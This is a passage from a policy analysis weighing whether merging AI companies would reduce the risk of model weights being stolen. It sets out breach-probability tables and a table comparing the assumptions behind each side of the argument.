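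Brundage and Ladish disagree less than their titles suggest. Ladish called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety because it needs no new basic science. He favoured a partnership between government and industry, and Brundage also wanted government leadership and shared research. They differ mainly over whether this will happen in time. Five years after Ladish's talk is early 2029, close to when the SL5 standard's drafters hope companies can reach SL5. RAND's 2026 finding that existing technology is enough for specialised SL5 centres supports Brundage, but only for centres that run finished models under tight restrictions. It does not show that a company could train and sell its newest model at that level of security.

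This dispute affects how much a merger could achieve. The next table again assumes the ratio form, a pooled budget, an attacker that strikes every holder with the same effort, and s = 0.

| Breach chance at each of four holders | At least one theft | Theft after merging | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 69% | 31 |
| 50% | 94% | 20% | 74 |
| 20% | 59% | 5.9% | 53 |
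| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | 3.7 |

If Brundage is right and companies can share the cost of making weights very hard to steal, a merger removes little further risk. If the doomers are right, even the merged holder will probably lose its weights. A merger would help most if separate companies could protect their weights only moderately well but a merged holder, being richer, could protect them much better.

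### The assumptions side by side

The table sets out which way each assumption pushes and how good the evidence for it is.

| Assumption | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A thief can use one company's model in place of another's | Fewer holders | Moderate: rivals have been close, but nobody has measured s |
| A state can attack every holder at once | Fewer holders | Moderate for the capacity of states, weak for their plans |
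| A pooled budget makes a site much safer | Fewer holders | Weak: no public data relate spending to breaches at AI companies |
| Some companies guard their weights much worse than others | Fewer holders, or a common standard | Moderate: public commitments differ, but actual security is mostly secret |
| Companies ignore the public's losses when they set budgets | One owner to a limited extent, regulation more so | Strong in theory, but the size of the gap is unknown |
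| A merger enlarges the prize and so the attack | More holders | Moderate that people try harder for bigger prizes, weak on how much a merger would add |
| A merger brings attacks forward | More holders | Weak: an argument without a documented case |
| A merged project has more staff and suppliers | More holders | Weak: the F-35 shows the danger, but the project's size is a guess |
| Government can protect several companies well | More holders | Weak: a draft standard exists, but no company has shown that it meets it |
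| Companies share flaws in common software | More holders than if flaws were independent | Strong that they share software, weak on how often it fails |
| An enemy may want to destroy the weights | More holders, or a protected backup | Weak: planners expect sabotage, but the likelihood is unknown |
| Distillation already provides much of a model's ability | Neither, but it lowers the stakes | Strong that it happens, weak on how much ability it transfers |

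Several of these assumptions depend on one another. A state that saw a merger as proof of AGI's importance would probably attack both sooner and harder, so a model shouldn't treat the two risks as independent. A government willing to pay for a single well-guarded project might also pay for guards at four companies, so a fair comparison would give both arrangements the same amount of public money. The assumption about differences between companies may be the easiest to check, since one red team could attack each company and give the results to a regulator without publishing them.
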